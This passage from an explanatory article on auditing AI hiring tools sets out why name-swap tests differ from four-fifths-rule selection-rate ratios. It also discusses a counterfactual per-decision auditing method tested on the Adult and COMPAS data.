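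These gaps are small. Across 24,000 pairs, a gap of 0.37 points means that Black candidates got about 90 more favourable answers than white candidates. Even a gap of 3.01 points would put the ratio of selection rates below four-fifths only if the model gave favourable answers to less than about 15% of the group it preferred. If it gave them to 50% of that group, the ratio would be 0.94.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* concludes that bias in either direction is unacceptable, since a screener should treat candidates equally whatever their race or sex. The reversal also means that an employer cannot assume a new version of a model behaves like the one it tested. This is also a problem for New York's audits, many of which do not identify the tool's version.

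### Why a tool can pass one test and fail the other

When a test changes only the name, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. The test therefore detects whether a tool treats people differently because of what their names suggest about race or sex, which is close to the legal idea of disparate treatment. When real applicants are compared by selection rate, the tool may also be responding to differences in their schooling, experience and choice of jobs.

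A tool that ignores names can still produce unequal selection rates. Suppose it selects 50% of applicants with unbroken careers and 10% of those with a gap in employment. If 10% of the men and 40% of the women have a gap, the tool selects 46% of the men and 34% of the women.

A hiring tool can discriminate against women and still select men and women at equal rates. Suppose a tool selects 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones when the name is a man's, but 50% and 10% when it is a woman's. If half of the men and three-quarters of the women are strong applicants, the tool selects 40% of each group.

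| | Effect of changing a man's name to a woman's | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that penalises career gaps | None | 46% | 34% | 0.74 |
| Tool that penalises women's names | −10 points | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

The first tool passes the name test, but its selection-rate ratio falls below four-fifths. An employer might be able to defend it by proving that career gaps predict poor job performance. The second tool has a selection-rate ratio of 1 but discriminates against every woman who applies.

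A name is only one clue to a person's group. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his lawyers argue that this could have revealed his race. An auditor who changed only the name would not detect a tool that marked down Morehouse graduates.

For these reasons, a ratio from a name test is not an adverse impact ratio under the four-fifths rule, which concerns the people who actually applied. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) blurs this difference by proposing to give a model the same job advert with different invented candidates and describing the result as an adverse-impact indicator consistent with the four-fifths rule. An employer can use such a test as a warning before publishing an advert, but cannot predict selection rates from it without knowing who will apply.

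### Testing individual decisions

A group's selection rate does not show which applicants a tool treated unfairly. Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (August 2026) proposes a test for each decision. The auditor changes the applicant's protected characteristics in the data to those of the advantaged group, scores the application again and compares the two scores. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for human review.

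Barach did not have access to a commercial applicant tracking system and instead trained simple models on the Adult income data and on COMPAS data, with race, sex and age as inputs to both. The Adult model "advanced" people it predicted to have high incomes. Its selection-rate ratio was 0.078 for women compared with men, and 0.386 for non-white people compared with white people. The COMPAS model's ratio for Black defendants was 0.645. All three ratios are below four-fifths, but they come from models built for the study, not tools that employers use.

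Changing the protected characteristics altered 8.0% of the decisions in the Adult data. Rejections became acceptances in 0.9% of all decisions, so acceptances must have become rejections in the other 7.1%. Reversing every flagged decision would have raised the ratio for women to 0.449, but mostly by rejecting men. Based on Barach's figures, the share of men accepted would have fallen from about 18% to 8%, while the share of women accepted would have risen from about 1.4% to 3.6%.

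Barach recommends human review instead of automatic reversal, and ranks decisions for review by how much the score changed. In the Adult data, the top 5% of that ranking contained 55% of the people who, according to this test, the model had wrongly rejected. Reviewing people from disadvantaged groups in no particular order would have found 6% of these wrongly rejected people after the same amount of work. But the ranking adds little, because the auditor already has both scores for every applicant and could list the 0.9% whose rejection would become an acceptance.

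The method has the same limitation as a name test. After all the reversals, the ratios for women and for non-white people were still below 0.6, because education and working hours also differ between the groups. Barach calls this "proxy leakage", but it is unclear from the data whether those characteristics are unfair substitutes for sex and race or legitimate qualifications. To find out, an employer would need to check whether education and working hours predict job performance.
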